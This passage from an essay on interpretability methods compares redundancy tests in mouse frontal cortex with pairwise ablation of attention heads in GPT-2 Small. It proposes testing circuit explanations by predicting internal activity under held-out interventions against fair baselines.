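Several interventions together can settle a question that one alone cannot, as research on how mice prepare movements shows. While a mouse waits to respond, neurons in a frontal area on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts its next movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, the two might hold separate copies and support each other, or each might need the other to maintain it. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and others briefly silenced one side. This disturbed the activity, but it soon returned to its earlier pattern. When the experimenters silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. The results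 suggest that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

Recording the activity was as important here as silencing it. From the mouse's final movement alone, the researchers might not have been able to tell a side that was never disturbed from one that quickly recovered. The pair of interventions mattered for the same reason as in the max(a, b) example, where silencing either signal alone had no effect but silencing both did.

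Testing every combination of components is impossible in a large network, but testing every pair may be feasible. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, for example, form 10,296 pairs. Testing pairs would find a head with a single backup, but not a function that three or more heads can each perform alone.

### Holding out the interventions

The activity flow test checks internal activity but leaves the system undisturbed, while circuit tests intervene but usually score only the output. A test that combines them would require the model to predict internal activity under interventions that the researcher never used to build it:

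1. Build the model from recordings of the undisturbed system and, if necessary, from some interventions.
2. Fix its weights, along with any translation between the network's activity and the variables in the explanation.
3. Choose new interventions for which the leading rival explanations predict different results.
4. Have the model predict the activity of all the recorded nodes that the change could reach, letting each generated value affect the next.
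5. Carry out the interventions and compare the predictions with the recordings, including the size of each change.

The interventions used to test the model have to differ in kind from those used to build it. If the researcher silences head A on 100 prompts to build the model and on 100 similar prompts to test it, the model only has to reproduce the average effect of silencing A. It is harder to predict what happens when the researcher silences a head they left alone while building the model, strengthens a signal instead of removing it, or changes two heads together.

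Silencing signals in pairs is a particularly good test of redundancy. In the max(a, b) example, silencing either signal alone doesn't change the output, so a model that adds up the separate effects predicts no change from silencing both, but doing so actually lowers the output by 3.

The researcher should also keep some recordings of undisturbed activity for testing. The false rule about gender and verbs passed every swap test, but ordinary sentences were enough to refute it. A model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions but not normal activity may describe something the system can be made to do rather than what it usually does.

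Some existing experiments come close to this design. A team at Anthropic compared the predicted and actual effects of changing features inside a language model, but with the attention patterns frozen. Mohapatra and Bassett predicted how one head would respond to a change in another, but they measured a new map for each prompt. In the worm, Randi and colleagues fitted a simulation to the responses of neurons and tested it on the same responses. A stricter test, which would need no new experiments, would divide those data by which neuron was stimulated and test the simulation only on neurons left out of the fit.

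The score also needs a fair comparison. Most interventions in a large network change most nodes very little, so a model that always predicts no change can have a small average error. The comparison should include that model, one that uses only correlations, and one with scrambled connections between the same layers or regions.

When a prediction fails, the internal recordings help locate the mistake. Suppose the model predicts that a target's activity will fall sharply after the researcher silences one of its sources, but the activity stays the same. If another source has become more active, the system has probably compensated, and holding that source at its original value should produce the fall. If no other source has changed, the modeled connection between the silenced source and the target may be false, or the target may be responding only to the larger of two signals. Silencing both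 sources, or raising the first above its normal level, would help distinguish these two explanations.
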